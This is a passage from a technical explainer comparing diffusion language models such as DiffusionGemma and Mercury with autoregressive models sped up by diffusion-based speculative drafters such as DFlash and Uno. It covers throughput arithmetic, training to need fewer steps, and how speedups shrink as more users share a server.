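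Other diffusion models often use a simpler rule that accepts a fixed number of the most confident tokens. *SetCommit* (2026) found that these tokens tend to be close together and may still depend strongly on unfinished text nearby. Researchers are working on rules that account for these dependencies, which could let models accept more tokens per step without more clashes.

In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded which tokens the server accepted at each step as DiffusionGemma produced 600 answers. It accepted about 25 tokens per step on school maths problems, 20 to 23 on programming tasks, 13 on open-ended instructions and only 6 on short factual answers. These numbers aren't quite the same as tokens per forward pass, because they count only the first time the server accepts each token and leave out padding. But they suggest that ordinary prose gets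 roughly half the benefit that maths and code do, which is still about twice what the team expects from speculative decoding.

In 380 of the 600 answers, the server also withdrew at least one token it had already accepted, with a median of two withdrawals per answer. Earlier positions tended to settle before later ones, except in structured data. DiffusionGemma is therefore more like an autoregressive model than its design suggests.

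### Training the model to need fewer steps

The DiffusionGemma team began with the finished weights of Gemma 4 and trained them in two stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning on the repair task described above, taught the model to denoise text, which it couldn't do before. After this stage it wrote well, but only with many steps, and its results kept improving up to a maximum of 192 steps per block.

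With a maximum of 48 steps, this version often broke down. In one example it worked through a physics problem correctly, then wrote closing brackets until it ran out of space, without ever giving an answer. Such loops are very predictable, so the entropy fell and the server stopped early, as if the model had finished. The broken version would therefore have looked fast if speed were judged by step count alone.

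The second stage combined *reinforcement learning*, which reinforces the model's high-scoring answers, with *sampler distillation*. In distillation, the model generated answers using many steps, then was trained to reach the same quality in fewer. This made the model more certain of its predictions, so the stopping rule took effect sooner and the next round of training answers needed fewer steps too. The model kept getting faster even after its scores levelled off.

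This stage raised tokens per forward pass from about 5 to nearly 20. It also scored 10 points higher than the first stage on average across a set of hard science questions and a set of programming problems. Google's Sudoku experiment shows the same link between certainty and speed. The standard DiffusionGemma took about 41 steps per puzzle and solved none. After fine-tuning on Sudoku, it took about 11 steps and solved 84%.

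As a side effect, the training made answers almost half as long. This shortens the wait further, but the team acknowledges that it gives up some of the benefit of longer reasoning. The model also occasionally gets stuck repeating a word such as "the", which the team attributes to the small number of steps.

Diffusion doesn't yield 20 tokens per pass without this kind of training. In the team's own comparison, two other open diffusion models, Nemotron Diffusion (14 billion weights) and LLaDA 2.1 Flash (100 billion), produced only 1.79 and 4.63 tokens per pass, respectively. Neither figure is above the range the team gives for speculative decoding.

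This also makes the comparison with Gemma 4 less direct than it looks. Google retrained DiffusionGemma to be fast, partly by making its output more predictable, but didn't do the same for Gemma 4. More predictable output is usually easier for a drafter to guess, so similar training would probably raise the drafter's acceptance rate on Gemma 4. The resulting model would differ from the original Gemma 4, as DiffusionGemma already does.

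### The arithmetic for one user

A diffusion model's speed is the number of tokens per forward pass divided by the time per pass. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives 13.56 milliseconds per denoising step for one user on an H100 with 8-bit weights, a 4,096-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer. Over seven benchmarks the model averaged 19.74 tokens per pass, so

speed = 19.74 ÷ 0.01356 seconds = 1,456 tokens per second.

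On the same chip, Gemma 4 produced 204 tokens per second without speculation and 303 with MTP. DiffusionGemma was therefore 7.1 times faster than Gemma 4 without speculation and 4.8 times faster than Gemma 4 with MTP.

At 204 tokens per second, Gemma 4 takes 4.9 milliseconds per token. A DiffusionGemma step takes 2.8 times as long but yields 19.74 times as many tokens, which again makes it 7.1 times as fast (19.74 ÷ 2.8). To match this with speculative decoding, Gemma 4 would need 7.1 tokens per pass, even if drafting and checking took no extra time. Under the same generous assumption, it would reach 1,224 tokens per second at 6 tokens per pass, the top of the team's range. The MTP drafter in this test yielded only 1.4 tokens per pass, so the 4.8-fold lead is over a weak example of speculative decoding.

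DiffusionGemma's speed also varies a lot from task to task:

| Task | Denoising steps per block | Tokens per forward pass | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 9.1 | 23.2 | 1,866 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 9.4 | 23.0 | 1,838 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 12.6 | 19.3 | 1,365 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 15.1 | 16.7 | 1,208 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 17.1 | 15.1 | 951 |
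| Following instructions, without reasoning (IFEval) | 14.4 | 9.0 | 732 |

The first five rows are for the model's reasoning mode. Harder problems take more steps, and the Codeforces answers also averaged 11,600 tokens, which makes attention slower. The last row is low partly because those answers averaged only 239 tokens, but the chip still had to process all 256 positions in the block at every step. Even so, 732 tokens per second is 2.4 times the average for Gemma 4 with MTP.

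### Why 256 tokens take only three times as long as one

A DiffusionGemma step takes 12.63 milliseconds of GPU time, 3.2 times as much as a one-token step of Gemma 4. The arithmetic for 256 tokens would take only about 1 millisecond at the H100's peak rate. Most of the extra time goes to the experts, sampling and attention.

Gemma 4 has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and sends each token to eight of them. Sending 256 tokens to experts independently and at random would use nearly all 128. The team measured about 84, presumably because tokens from the same passage tend to use the same experts. The chip therefore reads about ten times as many experts as it does for one token, but this part of the step takes only 4.3 times as long. The team estimates that the corresponding part of a dense model, where one token already needs all the weights, would take less than twice as long for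 256 tokens as for one.

Sampling takes 3.06 milliseconds, compared with 0.56 for Gemma 4, and makes up almost a quarter of the step. The server computes 262,000 probabilities for each of 256 positions, or about 67 million, and prepares the summary for self-conditioning. The team wrote this part with standard software components so that others could modify it easily, which leaves room to make it faster.

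Attention takes about four times as long for 256 positions as for one token, because each position attends to all the others and to the cached text. The remaining operations take at most twice as long.

Part of DiffusionGemma's speed advantage comes from overheads that engineers could reduce in an autoregressive model. Gemma 4 reads about 3.8 GB of weights per token, which takes at least 1.1 milliseconds on an H100, but its step takes almost four milliseconds of GPU time. With 84 experts in use, a DiffusionGemma step reads very roughly 17 GB, which takes at least 5.2 milliseconds. If engineers could cut both models' steps to these minimum times, a diffusion step would take 4.6 times as long as a one-token step, and diffusion's lead over plain autoregressive generation would fall from 7.1 to about 4.3 times. The work on Ling-3.0-flash, where shorter rounds alone doubled the speed, suggests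 that such overheads are worth reducing. However, the same kind of work would also make diffusion faster in absolute terms.

All these figures are for a server with one user. In the team's own tests, the autoregressive model had higher total throughput at around 32 or more simultaneous requests.

### Does the lead survive in larger models?

DiffusionGemma is small by current standards, but there is a good theoretical reason to expect the speed lead to hold for larger dense models. The saturation point doesn't depend on the model's size, so a larger model slows diffusion and autoregressive generation equally. The lead would shrink only if larger diffusion models needed more denoising steps.

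Mixture-of-experts models are less favourable to diffusion, especially if they use only a small share of their weights for each token. Suppose a trillion-weight model uses 3% of its weights per token. If a block of 256 tokens needed two-thirds of the weights, as DiffusionGemma's blocks roughly do, each step would read about 22 times as many weights as a one-token pass. At the theoretical speed limit, producing 20 tokens per step would then bring no gain. Real one-token passes are slower than that limit, and speculative decoding also reads extra weights when it checks a draft, though for far fewer tokens. So results from a model of DiffusionGemma's size don't establish how much speed diffusion would gain in frontier models.

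The main evidence about larger diffusion models comes from Inception, which sells access to diffusion models called Mercury. *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, Mini and Small, as Transformers trained to predict several tokens in parallel. In October 2026 the company released Mercury 3, which Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* describes as more than 40 times larger than Mercury 1 but "just as fast". The company concludes that diffusion models follow the same scaling laws as autoregressive ones.

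Its chief executive, Stefano Ermon, had already gone further in March 2026. He said in The TWIML AI Podcast's *The Race to Production-Grade Diffusion LLMs with Stefano Ermon* (2026) that diffusion models "scale better than autoregressive models" and are cheaper to serve, as quoted in StationLM's *The TWIML AI Podcast*.

The advertised speeds of Mercury models have stayed almost constant across versions. LabIndex's *Mercury (Diffusion LLM)* lists 1,109 tokens per second for Mercury Coder Mini on an H100. Ermon's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* gives 1,107 for a model its developer believed was the largest diffusion language model anyone had trained at the time. The figure for Mercury 3 is 1,068.

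But Inception has published very little that would help anyone interpret these numbers. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, reports that the company won't say how many parameters Mercury 3 has. It didn't disclose the size of the first model at launch either, according to *Text Generation by Diffusion*. Without that starting size, a model forty times larger could be only slightly larger than DiffusionGemma or have hundreds of billions of weights. The comparison also uses total parameters, so if Mercury 3 is a mixture-of-experts model, the number it uses for each token may have grown much less.

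The hardware is just as unclear. The first model's figure was for an H100, while the Mercury 3 announcement mentions only "NVIDIA GPUs", without the type or number. Inception also gives no figures for denoising steps, tokens per pass or how many users shared the server. A much larger model can keep the same speed if the company runs it on newer chips, spreads it over more of them or improves the software. Hiner reports that Inception credits Mercury 3 agents with a 16% speed increase, on top of its engineers' improvements. Except for using fewer denoising steps, all of these changes would also speed up an autoregressive model.

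Mercury 3's constant speed therefore shows that Inception can serve a larger diffusion model quickly, but not how much of that speed comes from diffusion. No outside group had published a test of the model when *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the release the day after launch. Inception compared it with other companies' small commercial models, whose sizes and hardware are also unknown. To show that diffusion keeps its lead at larger sizes, Inception would have to test Mercury 3 against an autoregressive model of the same size that uses a good drafter and runs on the same chips.

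## The case that diffusion will mainly draft for ordinary models

Diffusion is fast because each pass proposes many tokens. Its output differs from an autoregressive model's because the diffusion model also selects which of those tokens to keep. A developer can instead use the diffusion model only to propose tokens and have an autoregressive model accept or reject them. The acceptance rule then preserves the autoregressive model's output distribution. On this view, diffusion is a better way to build a drafter, and nobody needs to replace the main model.

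### DFlash: a whole draft in one pass

A drafter that writes one token at a time needs eight passes for an eight-token draft, so developers keep it small. EAGLE-3's drafter has a single layer. A diffusion drafter fills in the whole draft in one pass, and the time hardly depends on the draft's length. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) used the time saved to give its drafter five layers, and still drafted 16 tokens in less time than EAGLE-3 took to draft eight.

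Each DFlash block starts with a token the main model has already generated, followed by 15 blanks. The drafter fills all the blanks at once, and the main model checks the predictions as usual. A small diffusion model drafts poorly on its own, speeding up generation by only about 2 to 3 times. DFlash therefore takes features from five of the main model's layers, merges them and puts them in the KV cache of every drafter layer. EAGLE-3 supplies such features only at the drafter's input, and their influence fades as the drafter gets deeper.

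Chen and colleagues tested the two changes separately on school maths problems, with five-layer drafters for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3:

| How it drafts | Where the features enter | Tokens per main-model pass | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time (EAGLE-3) | Input only | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| One token at a time | Every layer | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Whole block | Input only | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Whole block | Every layer | 4.2 | 3.3 |

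Drafting a whole block made the guesses worse, from 4.8 tokens per pass to 4.2, but it saved enough time to raise the speedup from 2.4x to 3.3x. Diffusion's advantage as a drafter is therefore its speed, and the accuracy comes largely from the main model's features.

On the 4- and 8-billion-weight Qwen3 models, with their reasoning mode off, DFlash was on average 4.9 times as fast as plain generation and 2.4 times as fast as EAGLE-3. When the models sampled their tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, the speedup over plain generation fell to 4.1. These tests used a research implementation. The team also ran DFlash in SGLang on one B200 chip, with different numbers of simultaneous requests:

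| Model and task | Drafter | 1 request | 8 requests | 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, competition maths | DFlash | 5.1 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, short programs | DFlash | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | DFlash | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | EAGLE-3, 10-token tree | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | EAGLE-3, 60-token tree | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

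The Llama results are the fairest comparison with EAGLE-3, because the team trained DFlash on the same data. For one user, DFlash was only about 1.3 times as fast as the better EAGLE-3 setup, with a similar lead on code and chat. In the Qwen3 tests, another group had trained the EAGLE-3 drafters, which probably explains part of DFlash's 2.4-fold lead.

DFlash also works on much larger models. LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* describes a DFlash drafter for Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights that uses 17 billion per token. On eight B200 chips, with one request at a time, the model wrote programs more than 4.3 times as fast with this drafter as with plain generation, and 1.5 times as fast as with its own MTP layers.

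Xiaomi's trillion-parameter model, which exceeds 1,000 tokens per second, also uses DFlash. Ling-3.0-flash reaches 1,120 tokens per second with DSpark, which combines the same kind of parallel drafter with a small autoregressive module. The fastest results for ordinary models therefore already depend on techniques from diffusion research.

### Uno: one network that drafts and checks

DFlash adds about a billion weights to an 8-billion-weight model and needs a separate cache. Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid both in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* by making the main model draft for itself. They freeze its weights and add *adapters*, small trainable corrections to each weight matrix. The resulting model, Uno, drafts by diffusion when the adapters are on and is exactly the original model when they are off.

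For a block of B tokens, one round works like this:

1. The server places B − 1 random tokens after the last finished token and runs the network once. The adapters are off at the finished token, so the network's prediction there is an exact sample of the next token. They are on at the random tokens, where the network guesses the tokens after that.
2. The server runs the network again with all adapters off and applies the standard acceptance rule to the guesses.

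A round yields between 2 and B + 1 tokens, where B is the block size. Each round takes two passes through the full network, so Uno produces at most (B + 1)/2 tokens per forward pass, which is 2.5 for a block of four and 8.5 for a block of 16.

The training goal follows from the acceptance rule. The probability β of keeping a draft, the overlap between p and q, can also be written as

β = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|.

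Sahoo and colleagues train the adapters to make Σ |p − q| small at every position, which directly raises the acceptance rate. The main model supplies p, so the adapters learn to predict its output. The adapters for Qwen3 8B have 0.35 billion weights and took 32 hours to train on 32 H200 chips, or about 1,000 chip-hours.

The team advertises speedups of up to 3 times, and up to 2 times at the largest batch that fits on the chip. The speedups in its direct comparisons with the unaccelerated models are smaller. With an 8-billion-weight model the team trained, Uno was 2.2 times as fast for one user and 1.5 times as fast with 64 requests, the most that one H200 could hold. With Qwen3 8B, it was 2.5 and 1.6 times as fast. At large batches Uno uses blocks of only four tokens, because the chip has less idle capacity for checking longer ones.

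A speedup at full load is useful for reinforcement learning, where much of the training time goes to generating practice answers in large batches. The team reports that Uno made this training up to 40% faster for maths and code, with a smaller gain for tool use and web search, where the model mostly waits for its tools. The adapters stayed fixed while training changed the main weights, but tokens per pass fell only from 2.25 to 2.10. An outdated drafter can't distort the practice answers, because the current weights check every token. The team has not yet published detailed results for this experiment.

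Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that Uno is faster than DFlash at every batch size. For one user of Qwen3 8B in reasoning mode, they measured 445 tokens per second for Uno, 370 for DFlash and 284 for EAGLE-3. But they used the published DFlash drafter, which comes with a recommendation to turn reasoning off. With reasoning on, it averaged 2.8 tokens per round across three maths and science tests. Chen and colleagues had reported 4.8 on the same tests with a drafter trained on reasoning text. At 4.8 tokens per round, DFlash would have reached more than 600 tokens per second, so the comparison doesn't establish that Uno is the better method.

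### Does Uno beat the diffusion models?

The most striking claim for Uno is that an 8-billion-weight model outperforms DiffusionGemma and Inception's Mercury 2. The first column below is for the model the team trained itself, and the second is for the same method applied to Qwen3 8B.

| | Uno, own model | Uno, Qwen3 8B | DiffusionGemma | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 68.4% | – | 18.7% | – |
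| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 68.0% | – | 19.7% | 36% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 77.1% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 77% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.1% | – |
| Tokens per second for one user | 405 | 445 | 836 | 769 |

Uno is lossless, so it preserves the quality of the autoregressive model underneath. Its scores are that model's scores, apart from random variation, and are weak evidence about the decoding method. The team trained the model on about 23 trillion tokens, then used reinforcement learning to train specialists in maths, code, tool use and web search and merged them into one model. With Qwen3 8B underneath, the same method scores ten points below DiffusionGemma on the science questions.

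To measure how much quality diffusion loses, we need to compare models built from the same base. Sahoo and colleagues list several diffusion models that other groups converted from Qwen3 8B. On a set of competition maths problems, one of these, SDAR, scores 72.0%, while Uno scores 96.4%. Another, I-DLM, scores 96.8% on the same problems but 69.6% on the harder AIME 2024, where Uno scores 76.7%. The loss therefore depends heavily on the conversion method. The cleanest test for DiffusionGemma would be to train Uno's adapters on Gemma 4, which nobody in this comparison did.

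For a single user, DiffusionGemma was about twice as fast as Uno in the table, with both models using 16-bit weights on an H200. Part of that gap comes from the main models, since DiffusionGemma activates only about 4 billion weights per token and Uno uses all of its 8 billion.

The team also claims that Uno's total throughput is 4.6 times that of Mercury 2. The team compared Uno at its largest possible batch with Mercury 2 at ten requests on Inception's commercial service. The ten-request test doesn't show how much Inception's servers could produce at full load.

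### Models with several modes

Uno alternates between drafting and checking passes. The model in *TiDAR* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) checks the current draft and prepares the next one in the same pass. The number of tokens that will survive the check isn't known in advance, so the model prepares a separate draft for every possible outcome and discards the ones it doesn't need.

With a draft of k tokens, each TiDAR pass processes k · (k + 1) positions. For k = 16 that is 272, just below the H100's saturation point of 295. One user therefore takes up nearly all the idle arithmetic, and two would exceed it. Liu and colleagues measured speed only for a single request, and they suggest shorter drafts for larger batches. With k = 8, a pass needs 72 positions per user, so four users would fit. In their tests on a small model, reducing k from 16 to 8 lowered the yield from 7.0 to 5.5 tokens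 per pass.

For one user on an H100, the smaller version of TiDAR was 4.7 times as fast as the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 it came from, and the larger version was 5.9 times as fast as Qwen3 8B. However, Liu and colleagues retrained all the weights so that the same network could both draft tokens and check them. The larger version averaged 65.3% on six maths and coding tests, compared with 68.1% for Qwen3 8B. The smaller version scored higher than its parent, but lower than an ordinary model that the team gave the same extra training. They acknowledge that speculative decoding guarantees the original model's output and TiDAR doesn't.

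NVIDIA continued this work with *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026), a family of models that can write autoregressively, write by diffusion, or draft by diffusion and check autoregressively. The developers found that getting close to the theoretical speed limit with diffusion alone remains an unsolved problem. They got the best results when the autoregressive mode checked the drafts, which also gave higher acceptance than multi-token prediction (MTP).

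Whether such a model counts as lossless depends on the comparison. If the check is strict, the output exactly matches that of the model's own autoregressive mode. A developer who trains a model this way from the start can run all quality and safety tests in that mode and rely on the results when drafting is on. But the model might have been better if all of its training had gone into next-token prediction. Uno avoids that risk by leaving the main weights unchanged.

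### More denoising, or a looser check

DFlash and Uno draft in a single denoising step, even though diffusion models usually write better with more steps. *Speculative Diffusion Is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* (Zorel, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) studies when extra steps are worthwhile by varying the number of steps together with the strictness of the acceptance rule.

To loosen the rule, the server replaces the main model's distribution p with a blend of p and the drafter's distribution q:

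target = (1 − λ) · p + λ · q.

At λ = 0 the method is lossless, and at λ = 1 the server accepts every drafted token. If the strict rule rejects a share d of drafted tokens, the blended rule rejects (1 − λ) · d. In the earlier example with p = (0.6, 0.4) and q = (0.8, 0.2), the strict rule rejects 20% of drafted tokens. At λ = 0.5 the target becomes (0.7, 0.3) and the server rejects 10%, but token A is now ten percentage points more likely than under p. Zorel and colleagues prove that, for a given limit on how far the target may move from p, no other target fixed before drafting gives higher acceptance. The proof covers one token at a time, so small shifts can still add up over a long answer.

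Their experiments included DiffusionGemma as a drafter for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4, and Dream, a 7-billion-weight diffusion model, as a drafter for the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5. In both cases, the best settings for high accuracy combined few denoising steps with a strict check, and the best settings for high speed combined more steps with a looser check. This makes sense because a strict check repairs a poor draft, though this takes some time. With a loose check, more of the draft enters the answer unchanged, so the draft's quality matters more.

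The group also tested several drafters with the same Qwen3 8B as the main model. Extra steps were never worthwhile for Uno, which its developers had trained for one-step drafts. They helped SDAR a lot, making it competitive with the specialised drafters at some settings. For a developer who insists on unchanged output, the results support one-step drafting.

Leniency also makes the difference between hybrids and standalone diffusion a matter of degree. A developer can raise the leniency parameter λ for more speed, but at λ = 1 the drafter alone determines the output.

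### How long a draft can usefully be

Developers of standalone diffusion models reply that the checking itself is the bottleneck. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* argues that a model without a separate check avoids it and can write longer blocks. The report also points out that DFlash's acceptance rate falls towards the end of each draft.

Measurements suggest that neither faster drafting nor longer drafts would add much speed. *DScale* (2026) reports that when DFlash ran with Qwen3 8B and 16 simultaneous requests on an A100, checking took 83% of the GPU time and drafting only 11%. Even a drafter that took no time would have made that system only about 12% faster. When Chen and colleagues doubled the block from 8 to 16 tokens, with a drafter trained for each length, the yield rose from 5.2 to 6.3 tokens per round on competition maths but only from 3.3 to 3.5 on chat, where the speedup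 hardly changed. DiffusionGemma, by comparison, averages about 20 tokens per pass.

Part of the decline comes from drafting in one step. In the example with "Buenos Aires" and "Hong Kong", even a perfect one-step drafter proposes a clashing second word half the time, and the main model rejects it. More denoising steps would let the drafter coordinate the words, but DSpark's small autoregressive module does this in less time.

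Better training can also reduce the decline in acceptance at later draft positions. *SpecDiff-2*, by Sandler, Christopher and colleagues, found that ordinary training for a diffusion drafter improves mainly the first few positions. Training the drafter to maximise the expected number of tokens accepted in a row made acceptance at later positions in a 32-token draft about 3.2 times as high on average. The paper reports average speedups of up to 5.5 times over plain generation. Training can therefore lengthen the usable part of a draft, but a hybrid still discards everything after the first rejected token, which standalone diffusion avoids.

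### What a full switch would still offer

If hybrids win, diffusion research will matter a great deal for speed without giving developers much reason to adopt diffusion language models. The speed incentive to adopt them will then depend on how much faster standalone diffusion is than a hybrid. In tests by Sahoo and colleagues, it was about twice as fast for one user, whereas DiffusionGemma was roughly five times as fast as Gemma 4 with a weak MTP drafter. The twofold figure comes from comparing two quite different models, so it is only a rough guide.

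Methods that make a diffusion model accurate in fewer steps could also make it a better drafter, so progress in diffusion won't necessarily widen the speed gap between diffusion models and ordinary models that use diffusion drafters. DiffusionGemma itself can draft text for an autoregressive check.

Hybrids are also easier to try, since the operator can turn the drafter off at any time. The evidence for them at large sizes is stronger too, with published speedups for a 397-billion-weight model on known hardware. The case for a full switch to diffusion therefore depends on users who want the extra speed enough to accept a different model.

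## How speculative decoding fares when many users share a server

Most of the speedups so far are for a single user, but providers usually batch requests. Batching and speculative decoding both use computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so the more users share a server, the less capacity is left for checking guessed tokens.

### When guesses stop being free

Suppose a server has a saturation point of 300 tokens. A pass with up to 300 tokens takes one unit of time, and a larger pass takes proportionally longer. Without speculation, B users put B tokens into each pass. With k drafted tokens per user they put in B × (k + 1), because the main model also processes each user's last finished token. If each user gets E tokens per pass on average, then

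speedup = E × max(1, B/300) ÷ max(1, B × (k + 1)/300).

With three drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 70%, E is 2.53. With up to 75 users, the pass holds at most 300 tokens and every user gets the full 2.53-fold speedup. With 150 users, it holds 600 tokens and takes twice as long, which halves the speedup to about 1.27. The speedup disappears near 190 users, and beyond that speculation slows the server down. The table compares three draft lengths at the same acceptance rate.

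| Users | 1 drafted token | 3 drafted tokens | 7 drafted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 2.53 | 3.14 |
| 75 | 1.70 | 2.53 | 1.57 |
| 150 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 190 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 300 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

The longest draft gives the largest speedup for one user and the smallest for 150. At 300 users and above, the speedup is E/(k + 1), the share of processed tokens that end up in an answer. That share can't exceed 1, so even a perfect drafter can't speed up a server that is already using all its arithmetic capacity.

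The example ignores the drafter's time and memory, and chips rarely reach their peak arithmetic rate, so in practice checking guesses starts to add time with fewer users than the example suggests. It also ignores the time spent reading KV caches, which has the opposite effect because otherwise idle arithmetic units can check guesses during that time. The example also assumes a dense model, a constant batch size and equally predictable text for every user.

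### Measurements on real servers

Liu and colleagues measured the decline in vLLM on H100 chips, with three-token drafts. For Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, EAGLE's speedup fell from 1.73 times with one user to 1.21 times with 128. Under the idealised model, the gain should disappear at 128 users, because each pass holds 512 tokens and takes about 1.7 times as long as reading the weights. Some gain remains because the chip also has to read 128 caches, which slows even a plain pass, so the extra arithmetic makes less difference.

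Larger models lost their gains faster as users were added. On chat, going from one user to 32 reduced EAGLE's speedup from 1.68 to 1.61 for the 8-billion-weight model, but from 1.96 to 1.72 for a 70-billion-weight one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model, which they spread over four chips, was already compute-bound. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 32 users with three-token drafts give each pass only 128 tokens to process, and neither the model's size nor the number of chips changes the saturation point. Cache size may matter more, because the smaller model has about 3.5 times as much cache per token of conversation, relative to its weights, which keeps it memory-bound for longer as users are added.

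Checking took between 42% and 95% of the running time in these tests, and its share grew with the batch. EAGLE's drafting took 12–20% of the time for one user but 3–7% for 512. At heavy load, then, most of the lost time goes to running the large model on tokens it will reject. Trees of alternative drafts increase this waste. In SGLang, a 21-token tree raised the speedup of Qwen3 8B on school maths from 1.65 to 1.85 times for one user, although the model accepted fewer than 10% of the drafted tokens. With 64 users, the tree was slower than plain generation on every task, while a simple three-token draft was still faster.

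In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper decline. They ran Qwen3 8B as a coding agent in vLLM on A100 chips. EAGLE-3 made the agent more than 2.5 times as fast as plain generation when the server handled one request at a time, but slower than plain generation when the batch limit was above 32. At a limit of 256, it ran at 0.85 times the plain speed.

The type of text explains part of the difference between the two studies. With the same model, chips and batch limit of 256, EAGLE-3 was 12% faster than plain generation on a set of ordinary prompts and 22% faster on summaries, but 12% slower on questions that came with retrieved documents.

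Draft length probably matters too. Wang and colleagues used vLLM's default settings for EAGLE-3 and don't say how many tokens it drafted. The main model rejected 53% of drafted tokens, so a pass with k drafted tokens would yield about 1 + 0.47k tokens, and a speedup of more than 2.5-fold would require drafts of at least four tokens. The rejection rate wasn't unusual. In Liu and colleagues' SGLang test on school maths, Qwen3 8B rejected 58% of the tokens in three-token drafts, yet speculation never caused a slowdown.

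The A100 also has a lower saturation point than the H100, about 153 tokens by the earlier formula. Even so, four-token drafts with this rejection rate should break even at nearly 90 users, so the GPU's compute limit alone doesn't explain a loss just above 32 users.

Software overhead may explain some of the rest. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JS²*, tested the adaptive modes of vLLM and SGLang with the draft length set to zero, so the drafter made no guesses. Compared with servers started without speculation, vLLM still lost 14–35% of its speed and SGLang 5–13%, because both kept running the code path for speculative decoding. They also found that on A100s, speculation stopped increasing speed at batch sizes of 52, 40 and 64 for models with 14, 32 and 70 billion weights. On the RTX 4090, a consumer chip, it stopped at 36 and 28 for the two smaller models.

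More accurate drafts can prevent the loss. Wang and colleagues' own method uses text lookup but searches only earlier steps of the same kind in the agent's current task, so it matches a tool call with previous tool calls. It also gives longer drafts to requests with more repetitive text. The rejection rate fell to 26%, and the coding agent ran 1.3 times as fast as with plain generation, at the same batch limit of 256.

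### How request rate sets the batch size

Most benchmarks fix the batch size, but on a live server it depends on how quickly requests arrive and how long each one takes. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, Shavit and colleagues, 2026) calculates it with Little's law: in any stable queue, the average number of requests in the system equals the arrival rate times the average time each spends there. If ten requests arrive per second and each takes 12 seconds, the server handles 120 at once. If speculation cuts the time to six seconds, the batch shrinks to 60, which leaves more spare computing capacity for guesses, a benefit that benchmarks with a fixed batch size miss.

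Kong and colleagues split the time per request into a fixed cost C₁, such as reading the weights, and a cost C₂ for each request in the batch:

L = C₁ + B × C₂.

By Little's law, B = R × L, where R is the number of requests per second. Substituting this gives

L = C₁ ÷ (1 − R × C₂),

so the time rises steeply as R × C₂ approaches 1 and the server nears its capacity. Suppose speculation multiplies the fixed cost by c₁ and the cost per request by c₂, and let r be the share of the plain server's capacity in use. Then

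speedup = (1/c₁) × (1 + (1 − c₂) × r/(1 − r)).

As a made-up example, suppose speculation halves the fixed processing time (c₁ = 0.5) and raises the processing time per request by 10% (c₂ = 1.1). That 10% matters much more as the server gets busier, so the speedup falls from 2 on an idle server to 1.8 at half capacity and 1.2 at 80%. Above about 83%, speculation makes responses slower.

To measure these factors, the group ran vLLM on A100s with drafts of one to ten tokens and artificially set acceptance rates of 50% to 100%. Speculation always reduced the fixed time, but it usually increased the time added by each request unless the acceptance rate was very high. Minimising the fixed time required much longer drafts than minimising the time added by each request, so a draft length tuned for one user is usually too long for a busy server.

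In the fits, unlike in the idealised example, checking a longer draft took barely any more time, and the drafter's own work accounted for most of the extra time per request. The fitted model covers servers only up to the point where they run out of memory and start interrupting requests, so it provides little evidence about fully saturated ones.

Load also varies over time. In an hour of Microsoft Azure traffic that Wen and colleagues replayed, requests averaged 152 per minute and peaked at 632, and no single draft length suits both rates.

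### Long contexts and sparse models

Each user in a batch has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce the number of cache reads per token. With long conversations, speculative decoding saves time by reducing these reads, because the chip reads a user's cache once to check a whole draft rather than once for every token.

For example, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 15 GiB at 16-bit precision, and its cache needs 128 KiB per token, or 1 GiB for a user with 8,192 tokens of context. With 48 such users, an H100 has to read 63 GiB in every pass, which takes about 20 milliseconds. With three-token drafts, each pass processes 192 tokens, and multiplying them by the weights takes only about 3 milliseconds. The chip has room for at most about 60 of these users, so it runs out of memory well before it runs out of arithmetic capacity.

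Meta's production experience supports this. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (Tang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that uses a drafter based on EAGLE and handles batches of one to more than 100 requests. At large batch sizes, speculation made the models 1.4 to 2.0 times as fast. Llama 3.1 8B gained more from speculation at large batches than at small ones, as one would expect if reading the caches took up most of each pass.

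Engineering also contributed to Tang and colleagues' results. They used smaller drafts for larger batches and removed points where the chips waited for the host processor. In an earlier vLLM test that they cite for contrast, EAGLE's speedup fell from 1.3 times with two requests to 0.7 times, a slowdown, with 48.

Mixture-of-experts models should have an advantage because they saturate later. With a saturation point near 1,900 tokens, Gemma 4 26B could check three-token drafts for about 475 users before arithmetic became the limit, compared with 75 in the idealised example. But drafted tokens also need experts of their own. If each token picks m of M experts at random, a pass with T tokens uses an expected share of

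1 − (1 − m/M)ᵀ

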